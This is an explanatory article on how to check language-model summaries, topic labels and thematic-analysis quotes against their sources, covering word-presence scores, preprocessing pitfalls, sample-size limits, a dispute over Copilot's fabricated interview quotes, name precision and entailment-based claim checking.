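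The next step is to search the source text, in its original form, for the string. If the string is there, the model copied it, and any typo is the writer's. If it is absent, a near match can show whether the model harmlessly corrected a misspelling, such as "recieve" to "receive", or misspelled a correct word itself.

A dictionary search should cover more than one language. Of the distinct words in the Ministral models' poems, 35% appeared in no other model family's poems, largely because these models, from a French company, mixed in French. A web search helps with names, though an empty result is only weak evidence that a name is invented.

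New coinages are the hardest to rule out, because dictionaries and language models both lag behind usage. Kim and colleagues asked five models to define Korean words that had first appeared in the year each model's training data ended, and the models could define only 13–30% of them. For words newer than their training data, commercial models gave a correct definition 11.1% of the time from the word alone and 31.2% of the time when they also saw one sentence that used it. A checker who asks a model about a strange word should therefore include the sentence, and should not treat the model's failure to recognize the word as evidence that it doesn't exist. Dated uses by several unconnected writers are much better evidence that a coinage is real.

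Models can also be poor at spotting misspellings. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B models pairs of strings, a misspelled word and its correct spelling cut into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The models did no better than chance, although they could repeat words cut up in this way more than 90% of the time. Larger models may do better. Asking a model what a strange word means is also risky. As *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) explains, a made-up word has no entry in the model's vocabulary, so the fragments it breaks into are the main clue to its meaning. Some fragments carry meaning, so a model could build a plausible definition of "dorffiefskee" from them.

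In a small language, the best judge is a fluent speaker, preferably more than one. In *Family Matters* (2025), two linguists, both native speakers of Faroese, scored sentences written by small models for vocabulary (including invented forms), grammar, coherence and fluency. Although they had agreed on guidelines and practised together, the correlation between their scores was only 0.546 overall.

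A few search results do not show that a term is correct. If Google's explanation is correct, "basilar ganglia" appears in real medical reports, but it is still a mistake there.

### Absent words that a good label needs

Very few absent words are non-words. Doi and colleagues looked at the topic words missing from the news texts and found that most were synonyms, related words or other forms of words in the texts.

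Some of the words counted as missing from the documents may appear in the original texts. The team counts "broncos" among the harmful ones, as a name that the documents lack. But the model and the word check both used cleaned texts, such as "wes welker concussion test bronco". Wes Welker played American football for the Denver Broncos, so very probably the original headline had "Broncos", the cleaning removed the "s", and GPT-3.5 restored it. The cleaning also deleted every word that occurred fewer than five times in the collection, so rare words can be missing from the cleaned texts alone.

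A label is often meant to supply a broader term. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between characteristic and descriptive labels. A characteristic label lists terms that are frequent in one group of documents and rare in the others. A descriptive label is what a human expert might write, and it need not contain any word from the documents. The characteristic label for one group of papers listed ten terms, including "higgs", "neutrino mass", "lepton" and "hadron collider". GPT-3.5 produced the descriptive label "Particle physics" from this list alone.

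Neither "particle" nor "physics" is on the list in the prompt, though both may well occur in the source papers. The paper gives eleven such pairs from astrophysics, and only one of the descriptive labels, "Active Galactic Nuclei", consists entirely of words from its list. Of the 27 words in the eleven labels, 17 are not on the lists. A check that required every word of a label to appear in the prompt would reject most of these labels, including "Planetary Science" for a group whose top terms are "Mars", "titan" and "ice".

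A broader term may not distinguish one group from the others. Murray and colleagues point out that descriptive labels can be vague and that characteristic ones are more specific. "Physics" would be accurate for the Higgs papers but useless in a collection that contains only physics. For this reason, they argue that a system should normally take all the groups into account when it labels one of them. A checker can similarly ask whether a reader who saw only the list of labels could tell which one to open.

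Indexers wanted words that were missing from the text long before chatbots existed. A keyphrase is a short phrase that states what a document is about, and search systems use it to find the document. *Zero-Shot Keyphrase Generation* (Mohan, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a keyphrase "present" if it appears word for word in the text and "absent" if the text only implies it. *An Analysis of Datasets, Metrics and Models in Keyphrase Generation* (Boudin and Aizawa, 2025) explains that absent keyphrases matter most for short documents, which often lack a suitable phrase. An absent keyphrase can be made up entirely of words from the text. For example, "pool repairs" is an absent keyphrase for the earlier text about the council's swimming pool, because "pool" and "repairs" both occur there, but not side by side.

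Models seem to be bad at absent keyphrases, but much of this comes from the way researchers score them. The usual score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the model's phrases that match a reference list, usually the authors' own keywords, and R is the share of the reference list that the model found. On a large set of computer science abstracts called KP20k, the best absent-keyphrase score in the papers that Boudin and Aizawa reviewed was about 11%. On the same set, Mohan and colleagues measured 2.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 20.1% for present keyphrases. A model that writes "car insurance" where the author chose "motor insurance" gets no credit, and absent phrases can vary more in wording because the text doesn't fix it. Boudin and Aizawa suspect that this strict matching explains part of the low scores. A score of 2.4% thus does not mean that 97.6% of the phrases were unsupported.

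### When a near-synonym misleads

Replacing a term with a broader one usually keeps a statement true, but a narrower one may make it false. Complaints about dachshunds are complaints about dogs, so the label "dogs" is supported, but labelling complaints about dogs "dachshunds" would be a guess. Negation reverses this. A hotel that refuses dogs also refuses dachshunds, but it may accept cats, so "Hotel bans animals" would be unsupported.

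*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists "unsupported specificity" among the errors in summaries by recent models. One paper reported that families of language models write in similar styles. A summary by the model Kimi claimed that the similarity was "most pronounced between GPT and Claude", but the paper had not singled out any pair. The claim is easy to believe because both names are real and fit the subject.

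Models can also invent narrower terms. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), researchers asked models for narrower terms within everyday Italian categories. The models often changed part of a real expression to make other expressions, such as turning the Italian for "five-armed candelabrum" into "thirteen-armed candelabrum". The thirteen-armed version is grammatical and made of real words, but the researchers found no evidence that anyone uses it.

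Words with similar everyday meanings can have different legal meanings. GPT-3.5 added "guilty", among other words, to the news texts. That word is supported if the headline reports a conviction or a guilty plea, but not if it reports only an arrest or a charge, because no court has decided that the person is guilty. Replacing "theft" with "robbery" is a similar mistake, because robbery involves force or the threat of it.

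The words "basal" and "basilar" look similar, but doctors usually treat a stroke in the basal ganglia very differently from one in the basilar artery. A useful summary may also need words that are absent from the original. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer at the US healthcare system Providence, gave The Verge the example of a note that reads "ASA 325 mg qd". A patient needs to read that this means an aspirin every day, though the note contains neither "aspirin" nor "day". But "ASA" can also refer to an assessment made before anaesthesia, and a model that chose this meaning would write an equally fluent sentence. Shah worries that people will stop reading the plain-language version once it has been right often enough.

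Other words imply a judgment. GPT-3.5 also added "refugees" to the news texts, which included headlines about a typhoon in the Philippines. The 1951 Refugee Convention defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there, which excludes people displaced by a storm within their own country. In a collection about migration, the choice between "refugees", "migrants" and "illegal immigrants" is part of the dispute. Replacing the documents' word in a label can add a judgment that the writers avoided or hide one that they made.

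### A procedure for absent words

The following steps sort most absent words. They assume that the checker has the original documents as well as any cleaned version.

1. Search the original documents for the word and its other forms. If only the ending differs and the meaning is the same, accept it.
2. Find out whether the word exists, using dictionaries in several languages, a name search and recent dated uses. If nothing turns up, treat it as a non-word and replace it.
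3. If it is a name, find what it refers to and whether the documents mention that person, place or thing under another name. If they don't, remove it.
4. If it is an ordinary word, find the passages it could rest on and put it into a full statement that begins "According to these documents". Reject it if the statement adds a detail or changes the event.
5. If it passes, check whether law, medicine or another field gives it a special meaning, and whether it expresses a judgment that the documents do not. If either is the case, use the documents' own word.

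A word in a label must also fit the group as a whole, and one matching headline is not enough for that.

The table applies the steps to six topic words that GPT-3.5 produced for the news texts but that do not appear in the cleaned versions. The verdict on the last four depends on the content of the headlines.

| Word | Deciding step | What to look for | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| broncos | 1 | The cleaned texts have "bronco" | Accept |
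| dorffiefskee | 2 | No known use as a word or name | Replace |
| gree | 3 | Companies in China and Japan have this name, but it could also be a fragment of "green" or "agree" | Remove, unless the original headlines cover one of the companies |
| attorney | 4 | Headlines about lawyers | Accept if it means a lawyer; check the exact office if it stands for "attorney general" |
| guilty | 4 | A conviction or a guilty plea | Reject if there are only arrests or charges |
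| refugees | 5 | People who fled across a border, and the word the headlines use for them | Use "displaced people" for those whom the typhoon drove from their homes |

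## Counting the words that do not occur in the source

A program first finds the words that do not occur in the source, and a checker then sorts them into synonyms, names and non-words. The search takes seconds, but its result depends on what the checker decides beforehand, such as which documents count as the source and whether "Broncos" should match "bronco".

### From a label to a list of misses

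The comparison has five steps.

1. Fix the source text. Save every document that the output should describe, in its original form, along with the exact prompt.
2. Split the output into words, and write down the rule for hyphens, apostrophes, numbers and small words such as "and".
3. Normalise both sides in the same way, for example by converting both to lower case.
4. Look up each output word among the source's words, and list the misses.
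5. Read every miss alongside the source text and sort it by hand.

The earlier label "Leeds pool shutdown and roof restoruction" shows how much the second step matters. Only "pool" and "roof" occur in the three-sentence text about the council's swimming pool, so 2 of the label's 6 words are present, or 33%. A checker who ignores small grammatical words leaves out "and", which is also missing from the text, and gets 2 of 5, or 40%.

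Hyphens cause similar trouble. *AgriLens* (Shakeel, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label topics in 22,814 articles and blog posts about farming, and one label was "UK-New Zealand Trade Deal". A program that splits only at spaces will look for "UK-New", which few articles are likely to contain. Splitting at the hyphen as well solves this, but then "New" can match any sentence containing "new". The program should also look up names of several words as whole phrases. Otherwise "basilar ganglia" would pass in any set of brain scan reports that contains the two words separately.

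Some words are counted as missing from the source only because the two texts store them differently. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and the two forms look identical on screen but don't match. Applying the same Unicode normalisation to both texts fixes this. Text extracted from a PDF may also contain "construc-" and "tion" where a line ended in the middle of a word, and rejoining the pieces lets the word match.

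It helps to match each word twice, first exactly and then with plural and verb endings removed, and to record which pass found it, so that the checker can review the looser matches separately. The checker should settle the matching rules on a small sample and not change them afterwards, because repeatedly loosening them after seeing the unmatched words can make almost any output look good.

The last step follows the earlier procedure for absent words. Searching the source also helps with some questions that a dictionary can't answer. For example, GPT-4 produced the topic word "thanksgivukkah" in Doi and colleagues' study. The word looks as odd as "dorffiefskee", but the news texts date from late 2013, when Thanksgiving fell during Hanukkah and people used the word. A search of the headlines shows whether the model could have copied it.

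### The word presence score

Doi and colleagues turned this comparison into a score:

word presence score = (topic words found in at least one document) / (all topic words)

A score of 1 means that every topic word occurs somewhere in the collection. The researchers asked each model for 5 or 15 topics of five words each, repeated this five times with the documents in a different order, and averaged the scores. Each published score is therefore based on about 125 or 375 words. With 125 words, one absent word lowers the average by 0.008, so small differences between models can be due to one or two words.

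The score ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that occurs in one of 11,000 headlines counts the same as a word that occurs in 1,000 of them. The formula also doesn't specify whether a word that appears in two topics counts once or twice. A checker who reports a score should say which way they counted, because models do repeat words across topics.

### How preparing the text creates false alarms

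Doi and colleagues list examples of the words that the news texts lacked, with one row for each system. The row for GPT-3.5 with the sequential prompt has ten words: "dorffiefskee", "broncos", "patriots", "health", "advancement", "ocean", "guilty", "france", "legal" and "attorney". The row for the parallel prompt also has ten words, including "attorney".

Two of these twenty entries, "broncos" (discussed earlier) and "patriots", are plurals of words that the texts did contain. "Patriot" is in a topic that LDA found in the same texts. GPT-3.5's average score with the sequential prompt and five topics was 0.975, or about three absent words in 125. If both plurals appeared in those runs, they would account for most of the shortfall. The twenty words are only examples, so they aren't enough to calculate a corrected score.

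Both false alarms came from how the texts were prepared. Besides deleting rare words, the team's software converted everything to lower case and deleted words of one or two letters. Word endings had also been removed, sometimes wrongly. One prepared headline reads "discus black friday shopping secret", where "discus" was almost certainly "discuss" until some program removed the final "s" as a plural ending. A model that restored the correct spelling would lose points for it.

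Other treatments have the opposite effect and hide words that really are absent.

| Treatment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Removing plural endings from the source only | "Broncos" counts as absent although the source has "bronco" |
| Deleting short words from the source | "EU" counts as absent however often the documents mention it |
| Deleting rare words from the source | A village that four complaints name counts as absent |
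| Using lower case on both sides | "Turkey", the country, matches a Thanksgiving turkey |
| Cutting words on both sides down to a stem | "University" can match "universe" |
| Searching inside longer words | "Gree" matches "green" |

The right version of the text to use depends on the question. GPT-3.5 was given only the prepared headlines, so "broncos" was not in its input, and someone studying how models behave may want to count it as an added word. Someone checking whether a label will mislead its readers should use the original documents, because readers will open those. Saving both versions allows either question to be answered.

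### Words from the wrong documents

A word can also pass the check because it occurs in some unrelated document. In the news texts, LDA found the topic "kobe bryant chelsea lakers basel". Kobe Bryant played basketball for the Lakers, while Chelsea and Basel are European football clubs that had a match at the time. Another system, TSCTM, produced "china zone african japan johansson". Both topics get a perfect word presence score, although probably no single news story would contain all the words of either.

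The risk grows when a label describes only part of a collection. In another experiment, Doi and colleagues asked GPT-4 for only the science topics in 500 newsgroup posts. Only 57 of the posts belonged to the science category, but the word presence score used all 500 as the reference. If a science topic included a word that occurred only in a post about politics, the score would have counted that word as present.

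Shakeel and colleagues avoid this by matching each label with its own topic's documents:

label score = (label words found in the topic's representative documents) / (all label words)

But "representative documents" are only some of the group's documents, so a word that occurs only in the others becomes a new false alarm.

In the same paper, Shakeel and colleagues combine the label score with a measure of similarity in meaning to catch labels that sound right but have no basis in the documents. Their system uses a small language model to convert the label and a description of the topic into embeddings, then computes the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. It flags a label if the similarity is above 0.7 and the label score is below 0.3.

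The rule can flag good labels and pass bad ones. A good label that uses a broader term, such as "Particle physics" for papers that mention only Higgs bosons and neutrinos, would have high similarity and low presence, so the rule would flag it. A label with one invented name and three correct words scores 0.75 and passes. In a label of up to three words, one correct word prevents a flag, because one in three is 0.33. The invented label about the Leeds pool, with a score of 0.33 or 0.40, would also pass, although it contains an imported name and a non-word.

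The rule would also usually miss a label with no connection to its topic, because the label's similarity would be low. The average similarity was 0.640 for one of the two models tested and 0.699 for the other, so many labels probably fell below the threshold whatever words they contained. The paper doesn't report how many labels the rule flagged or how many of those were wrong.

A simpler alternative is to look up each word in the prompt, the group's documents and the rest of the collection, and report how many of the group's documents contain it. A word found only outside the group deserves the same attention as an absent one. So does a word found in one document out of five hundred, even though both scores count it as present.

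Both papers also measure coverage, the share of documents that contain at least one of the output's words. Low coverage can reveal a topic that describes very few documents, but a single common word can make coverage high. In a collection about farming, a label that contains "agriculture" will cover many documents whatever its other words are.

### Errors per word, per label and per summary

Suppose that 5% of a model's topic words are absent from the source. If each word is absent or present independently of the others, the chance that all five words of a topic are present is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The share of topics with at least one absent word is therefore

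1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The same 5% looks very different depending on the unit.

| Unit | Share with at least one absent word |
|---|---|
| Single word | 5% |
| Label of three words | 14% |
| Topic of five words | 23% |
| List of 15 five-word topics | 98% |
| Summary of 100 words | 99% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If every topic had either five absent words or none, only 5% of topics would be affected. If no topic had more than one, 25% would be. A checker who has the data should count the affected topics directly and use the formula only to interpret someone else's per-word rate.

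Even a low rate of invented words can affect many passages. In the Irish translations that Castilho and colleagues examined, ChatGPT 4.0 invented 0.86 nouns and verbs per 1,000 tokens. If every token were equally likely to be one of these inventions, about 35% of 500-token passages would contain at least one. An editor who has to approve each passage needs to know this percentage, while the rate per 1,000 tokens is what someone needs to compare models on texts of different lengths.

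Denominators can also differ within a single study. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked fourteen language models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and to back every claim with a word-for-word quote. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 69.0% of the quotes matched the guideline, but only 56.5% of the claims had a matching quote, because the model gave no quote for many claims.

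The average absence rate also depends on whether it is taken over labels or over words. Averaging over labels gives a two-word label as much weight as a ten-word one, while pooling the words gives each word equal weight. If a two-word label has one absent word and an eight-word label has none, the average over labels is 25%, but the pooled rate is 10%.

### How much a clean sample can show

A program can look up every word, but people can only inspect some of the results by hand. When they find no errors in a small sample, the true error rate may still be substantial. Suppose that a share p of all items is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen items are all correct is

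(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for larger samples

| Items checked, no errors found | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if a sample of 100 labels contains no errors, the true error rate could therefore be as high as 3%. One error among the 100 raises that limit to about 4.7%. Sampling by hand is a poor method for errors as rare as non-words. It makes more sense to have a program list every word that does not occur in the source and to inspect only those words.

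Some published checks are very small. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data* describes an interview study in which researchers merged all their transcripts into one file for Microsoft's assistant Copilot. They checked about five times, at random, whether Copilot was taking quotes from the right participants. Even if all five checks found no error, up to 45% of the attributions could have been wrong.

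The formula assumes that the items are independent and that the checker chose them at random. Fifty labels from a single run are less informative than fifty from different runs and collections, because one confusing document can cause several errors in the same run. A sample of last month's output may not represent this month's if the model or the documents have changed.

### The dispute over fabricated quotes

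These issues all come up in a recent dispute about interview research. In thematic analysis, a researcher reads interviews or other documents, identifies recurring themes, and supports each with quotes. A quote is easier to check than a label because it should match the source word for word.

In *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues tested Copilot on five health-related datasets that other researchers had already analysed and published. In September 2024 they uploaded each dataset with one prompt asking for four to eight themes with supporting quotes in at most 800 words. They then searched the data for each quote, first as a whole and then in pieces of three words. If they found nothing similar, they counted the quote as fabricated.

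On average, 57.5% of Copilot's quotes were fabricated and 6.5% were modified, with some words changed but the message intact. Four of the five outputs contained fabricated quotes, and all 14 quotes in the fifth were accurate. The article's text also gives a fabrication rate of 44.5%, but its table lists that number as the standard deviation.

The averages imply 58 quotes, 33 of them fabricated, so the pooled rate is 57%, almost the same as the average rate. But the rate varied so much between datasets that a standard 95% interval for the average runs from about 2% to over 100%. The study shows convincingly that Copilot often invented quotes in these tests, but provides little evidence of how often it would do so with other interviews.

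Jowsey and colleagues also checked the quotes that human researchers had published, and on average could not find 14.8% of them in the data. For one dataset, the original researchers had interviewed 54 people but released only 15 transcripts, so many of the missing quotes may come from the other 39. The paper acknowledges this and calls those quotes potentially fabricated. The pooled rate for human researchers is lower, at 12% (15 of 127 quotes), because the average gives each dataset equal weight, however few quotes it has. *Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the incorrect supplementary tables and figure about the quotes and themes.

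De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, argues that the experiment was badly designed because it asked too much of Copilot. Copilot received a whole dataset and had to carry out every stage of the analysis at once, with no chance to improve its answer. To show that a different design gives different results, De Paoli reanalysed one of the five datasets, which contained interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder. GPT-4o read the interviews one at a time and carried out the later stages using separate prompts.

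Copilot had given eight quotes for this dataset, but it had fabricated seven and modified the other. GPT-4o extracted 273 quotes. De Paoli checked 21 of them and traced them all to the interviews, although GPT-4o had shortened four.

The difference between seven fabrications in eight quotes and none in 21 is too large to be plausibly due to chance, even if the eight quotes all came from one response. But the sample doesn't show that all 273 quotes were genuine. If De Paoli chose the 21 at random, up to roughly 35 of the 273, or about 13%, could still be fabricated. De Paoli acknowledges in a footnote that the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, but says the aim was not to test a hypothesis. Checking all 273 with a program would have removed the sampling error.

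De Paoli also changed several things at once, including the model, the date, the prompts and the amount of text per prompt, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Jowsey and colleagues had written that better prompting might give more accurate quotes and that their results might not apply to other models or later versions of Copilot. The two results are therefore compatible. An all-in-one prompt to Copilot in 2024 produced many false quotes, and a step-by-step process with GPT-4o produced none in a small sample.

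*We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a statement by 419 researchers from 32 countries, argues that some kinds of analysis require a human researcher who reflects on their own position. This objection would apply even if a model's quotes were all accurate. De Paoli replies that it rests on philosophical assumptions about humans and machines, and that researchers should judge the combined work of person and model by testing it.

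### Exact, altered and missing quotes

The four shortened quotes show why a quote check needs more than two outcomes. In one, an interviewee said there was "never any childcare or school holidays or whatever" and, a few words later, "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined "never any childcare" to the second phrase. De Paoli considers this an acceptable ellipsis, similar to what guides for writing up interviews recommend. The human researchers had also tidied the passage in their published article. But GPT-4o's version, as De Paoli prints it, has no mark to show that words are missing.

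Under a strict rule, 17 of the 21 quotes (81%) were exact and four (19%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 40%) were altered. Jowsey and colleagues would probably have classed these four as "modified", so even with their categories De Paoli's sample would contain no fabrications.

Zhang and colleagues use a program to sort matches into three kinds. An exact match agrees character for character. A normalised match may differ in capitals, symbols or formatting. An elided match may leave out words in the middle if an ellipsis marks the gap. GPT-4o's childcare quote would fail all three tests, and a checker would then have to decide whether the omission changed the meaning.

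The count has to allow for small differences because models make minor changes even when the prompt asks for exact wording. *TimeStampEval* (2025), which matches quotes from the edited record of the US Congress with automatic transcripts of the speeches, reports changes to punctuation, abbreviations and contractions. A checker should also find out which version of a speech or interview the model received, since an edited transcript and a raw one can differ in almost every sentence.

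A quote that matches nothing in the source may be a summary rather than an invention. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), a study of mental health interviews, one version of GPT-4o produced 251 excerpts, of which 68 (27%) were interpretive summaries instead of direct quotes. Such a summary may be accurate, but putting it in quotation marks is misleading. Another two excerpts contained only the interviewer's words. They would pass a word-for-word search but are not evidence of what the participant thinks, so the program should also check who was speaking.

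"Not found" and "fabricated" should therefore be separate categories. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared a life story written by a language model with records of the person's life, day by day. Of the 366 days, 354 (96.7%, 95% interval 94.4% to 98.1%) failed the check. An earlier summary of the same audit had described about 350 days as containing a fabricated anecdote. The paper uses "fabricated" only for the 19 days (5.2%) that the records contradict, because an event can be real without leaving a record. Quotes can be checked more conclusively against a complete interview transcript, which should contain everything the person said. When transcripts are missing, as for the 39 unreleased interviews, a quote that is not found may still be real.

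A quote can match its source and still not support the claim beside it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all of Claude Opus 5's quotes matched the guidelines, and 98.0% of its claims had at least one quote. But according to an LLM judge, the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of the claims and partially supported most of the others. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. So most of the claims had a basis in the source, but the model had quoted too little of it.

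A related problem occurs in interview research. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a language model and a human researcher selected the same quotes, but the model often interpreted them too generally. The researchers used its summaries mainly to find relevant passages, then interpreted those passages in the original transcripts.

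## Checking names and statements in context

Most names have several words and more than one correct form, so looking up single words is a poor way to check them. Whole statements are harder to check, because a sentence can be false even if every word in it comes from the source. Software can check both, and it finds many errors that a word search misses. It also makes mistakes, which anyone reporting an error rate has to allow for.

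### Finding and matching names

Named-entity recognition software marks each stretch of text that names a person, organisation, place or similar. A program can then look for each of these names in the source. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, turned this into a score:

name precision = (output names found in the source) / (all output names)

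In one example, a summariser wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article mentioned Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so the summary's name precision is 2/3.

Nan and colleagues ignored capital letters and accepted a name if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", occurred in the source. "Barack Obama" matches a source that has only "Obama". This prevents many false alarms but also lets errors through. "Jean-Claude Juncker" passes when the article has only "Mr Juncker", although the model supplied the first name. "Nigel Goldsmith" passes when the article is about Zac Goldsmith, and "Harvard University" passes if the source mentions any university. A safer rule is to accept shortened forms automatically and list every output name that contains a word missing from the source. Nan and colleagues checked their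 software by hand on ten summaries and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as 26%.

Synonyms and abbreviations cause false alarms. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, expand acronyms so that "WHO" matches "World Health Organization", but this doesn't match "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". In one medical example, a summary with fabricated conditions therefore got a higher name score (0.298) than a good summary that used synonyms (0.272). When they replaced each term with its code in the Unified Medical Language System, a database that gives all names of a medical concept the same code, the good summary's score rose to 0.470 and the bad one's to 0.345. Across 50 medical articles, the average gain was only 0.007, so the problem seems to be serious only in texts with many synonyms.

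A list of aliases can also create false matches. The database links "ASA" to aspirin, but a hospital note may use "ASA" to mean the anaesthetic assessment. *Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) recommends entity disambiguation, which uses the surrounding text to decide what a name refers to. The same method helps when two people in a document share a surname.

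Nan and colleagues left out dates and numbers because these can be written in many ways. Katwe and colleagues compare values instead of strings, so "2,500" matches "2.5K". They allow a difference of 5% for rounding and accept totals that can be calculated from figures in the source. The rounding rule should not apply to years, since 2016 and 2026 differ by only 0.5%.

### What is lost when a reference summary enters the score

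Katwe and colleagues introduced the Composite Hallucination Index in September 2026. It compares a model's summary with both the source text and a reference summary that a person has written for the same text. The index combines scores for names, relations and quantities. The name score uses three sets of names: S from the source, R from the reference and G from the generated summary. Vertical bars stand for the number of names in a set, and ∩ for the names that sets share.

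a = 3·|S∩R∩G| / (|S| + |R| + |G|)

b = 2·|R∩G| / (|R| + |G|)

c = 2·|S∩G| / (|S| + |G|)

d = (names in G that are in neither S nor R) / |G|

m = (|R| − |S∩R| + |S∩R∩G|) / (|R| + |G|)

name score = (eᵃ + eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵇ + eᶜ + eᵈ + eᵐ)

A higher score should mean fewer errors. The terms a and b raise the score, and b does so for any name that the summary shares with the reference, even if the source lacks that name. The score falls for names copied from the source (c), invented names (d), and names in the reference that the summary omits (m).

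The coffee example shows the effect of the reference. Suppose the source names only Italy and the Netherlands. One summary names these two countries, and another adds the UK.

| Names in the summary | Name precision | Name score if the reference has Italy and the Netherlands | Name score if the reference also has the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Netherlands | 100% | 0.503 | 0.453 |
| Italy, Netherlands, UK | 67% | 0.473 | 0.498 |

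If the person who wrote the reference also added the UK, the unfaithful summary gets the higher score. This can easily happen. Nan and colleagues measured name precision in human reference summaries and found 96.6% for a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles but only 79.3% for XSum, the BBC collection, so about a fifth of the names in XSum's references are missing from the articles.

Another problem with the formula is that the term m rises when a summary keeps a name that the source and the reference share, which is the opposite of an omission. The name score also can't exceed about 0.64, so the 0.92 in one of the paper's case studies must come from a different calculation.

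A reference helps to reveal omissions, which name precision ignores, but the resulting score reflects the choice of content more than faithfulness. Across 16 summarisers, the score's correlation with human ratings was 0.62 for relevance and only 0.15 for consistency with the source. For individual summaries, its correlation with consistency was 0.058, compared with 0.38 for MiniCheck, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a sentence. Most labels also have no reference. Someone checking for unsupported names should therefore use name precision and count omissions separately.

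### Rare words as a warning sign

Some methods try to find suspicious names without reading the source. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) tests whether unsupported names and numbers tend to consist of rarer words. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin scored 985 names and numbers from 500 news summaries by how rare their tokens are in Wikipedia, and also gave each two more elaborate scores.

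They measured success with the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported item scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Under a strict definition, an item was unsupported if its exact form did not appear in the article. This applied to 414 of the 985 items, and all three scores had an AUC of about 0.37, worse than chance. Under a relaxed definition, an item was unsupported only if none of its main words appeared in the article. Among the 550 names of people, organisations and places, this applied to 66, and the simple rarity score reached an AUC of 0.62.

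Even 0.62 is weak, since a supported name would still look more suspicious than an unsupported one 38% of the time. The test used string matching to decide which names were unsupported, so anyone with the source can run the same search and get the right answer. A rarity score is worth considering only when the source is unavailable or there is too much output to search.

### Splitting a summary into claims

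Even a perfect name check misses a real name in the wrong place, such as the "Swansea Bay Power Station". Finding these errors requires checking what the output says about each name. Take the earlier text about the swimming pool:

> The council closed the swimming pool in March after inspectors found cracks in the roof. Swimmers now travel to the next town. Repairs will cost two million pounds.

Suppose that a model summarises it in two sentences:

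> The council shut the pool in March after swimmers found cracks in the roof. Repairs will cost the council two million pounds.

Of the 22 words in this summary, 21 occur in the source. The only absent word, "shut", is a harmless synonym. But inspectors, not swimmers, found the cracks. The source also doesn't specify who will pay, so it could be an insurer.

Many checking methods start by splitting the output into claims that can each be right or wrong on their own.

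| Claim | Supported by the source? |
|---|---|
| The council shut the pool. | Yes |
| The pool shut in March. | Yes |
| The pool shut after someone found cracks in the roof. | Yes |
| Swimmers found the cracks. | No, inspectors did |
| Repairs will cost two million pounds. | Yes |
| The council will pay for the repairs. | No, the source doesn't say |

Two of the six claims are unsupported, which gives an error rate of 33%. If the first three claims were combined into one, the rate would be two in four, or 50%. Counting sentences gives 100%, because each sentence contains an error. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that results from different ways of splitting a text are not interchangeable, even when the scores have similar names.

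Having people mark the errors in a text instead of listing its claims doesn't solve this, because they disagree about where an error begins and ends. One person might mark "swimmers" and another "swimmers found cracks". Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's markings in 154 English texts with the majority view of the other annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.29 when the boundaries had to be identical and 0.65 when partial overlap also counted.

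A checker needs to compare each claim with the whole source. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) explains that comparing one sentence with another is not enough, partly because pronouns and similar links connect different parts of a document. In the pool text, the sentence about repairs doesn't mention the pool or its roof, so the checker has to read the first sentence to find out what needs repairing.

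### Entailment, questions and judges

An entailment model judges whether one text follows from another. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) explains that the source is the premise and the output is the hypothesis. The model gives the probability that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and often the probabilities that it contradicts the premise or does neither. A program then flags every claim whose probability of following is below a threshold, such as 0.5. For the pool summary, a good model should accept the claim that the council shut the pool, because "shut" and "closed" mean the same. It should reject the claim that swimmers found the cracks, and find that the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the council will pay. Many entailment models accept only short inputs, so a long source must be split, and the evidence for a claim may be spread over several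 pieces.

Question-answering methods turn the summary into questions, answer each one from the summary and from the source, and compare the answers.

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| When did the pool shut? | March | March |
| Who found the cracks? | Swimmers | Inspectors |
| How much will repairs cost? | Two million pounds | Two million pounds |
| Who will pay for the repairs? | The council | No answer |

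Two of the four answers agree, so the score is 0.5. A human checker can also use the mismatches to see what to look for. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) points out that the result depends on both the model that writes the questions and the model that answers them. The method misses an error about who will pay if the first model writes no question about it, and it raises a false alarm if the second model misreads the source. Running both models also takes a lot of computing power.

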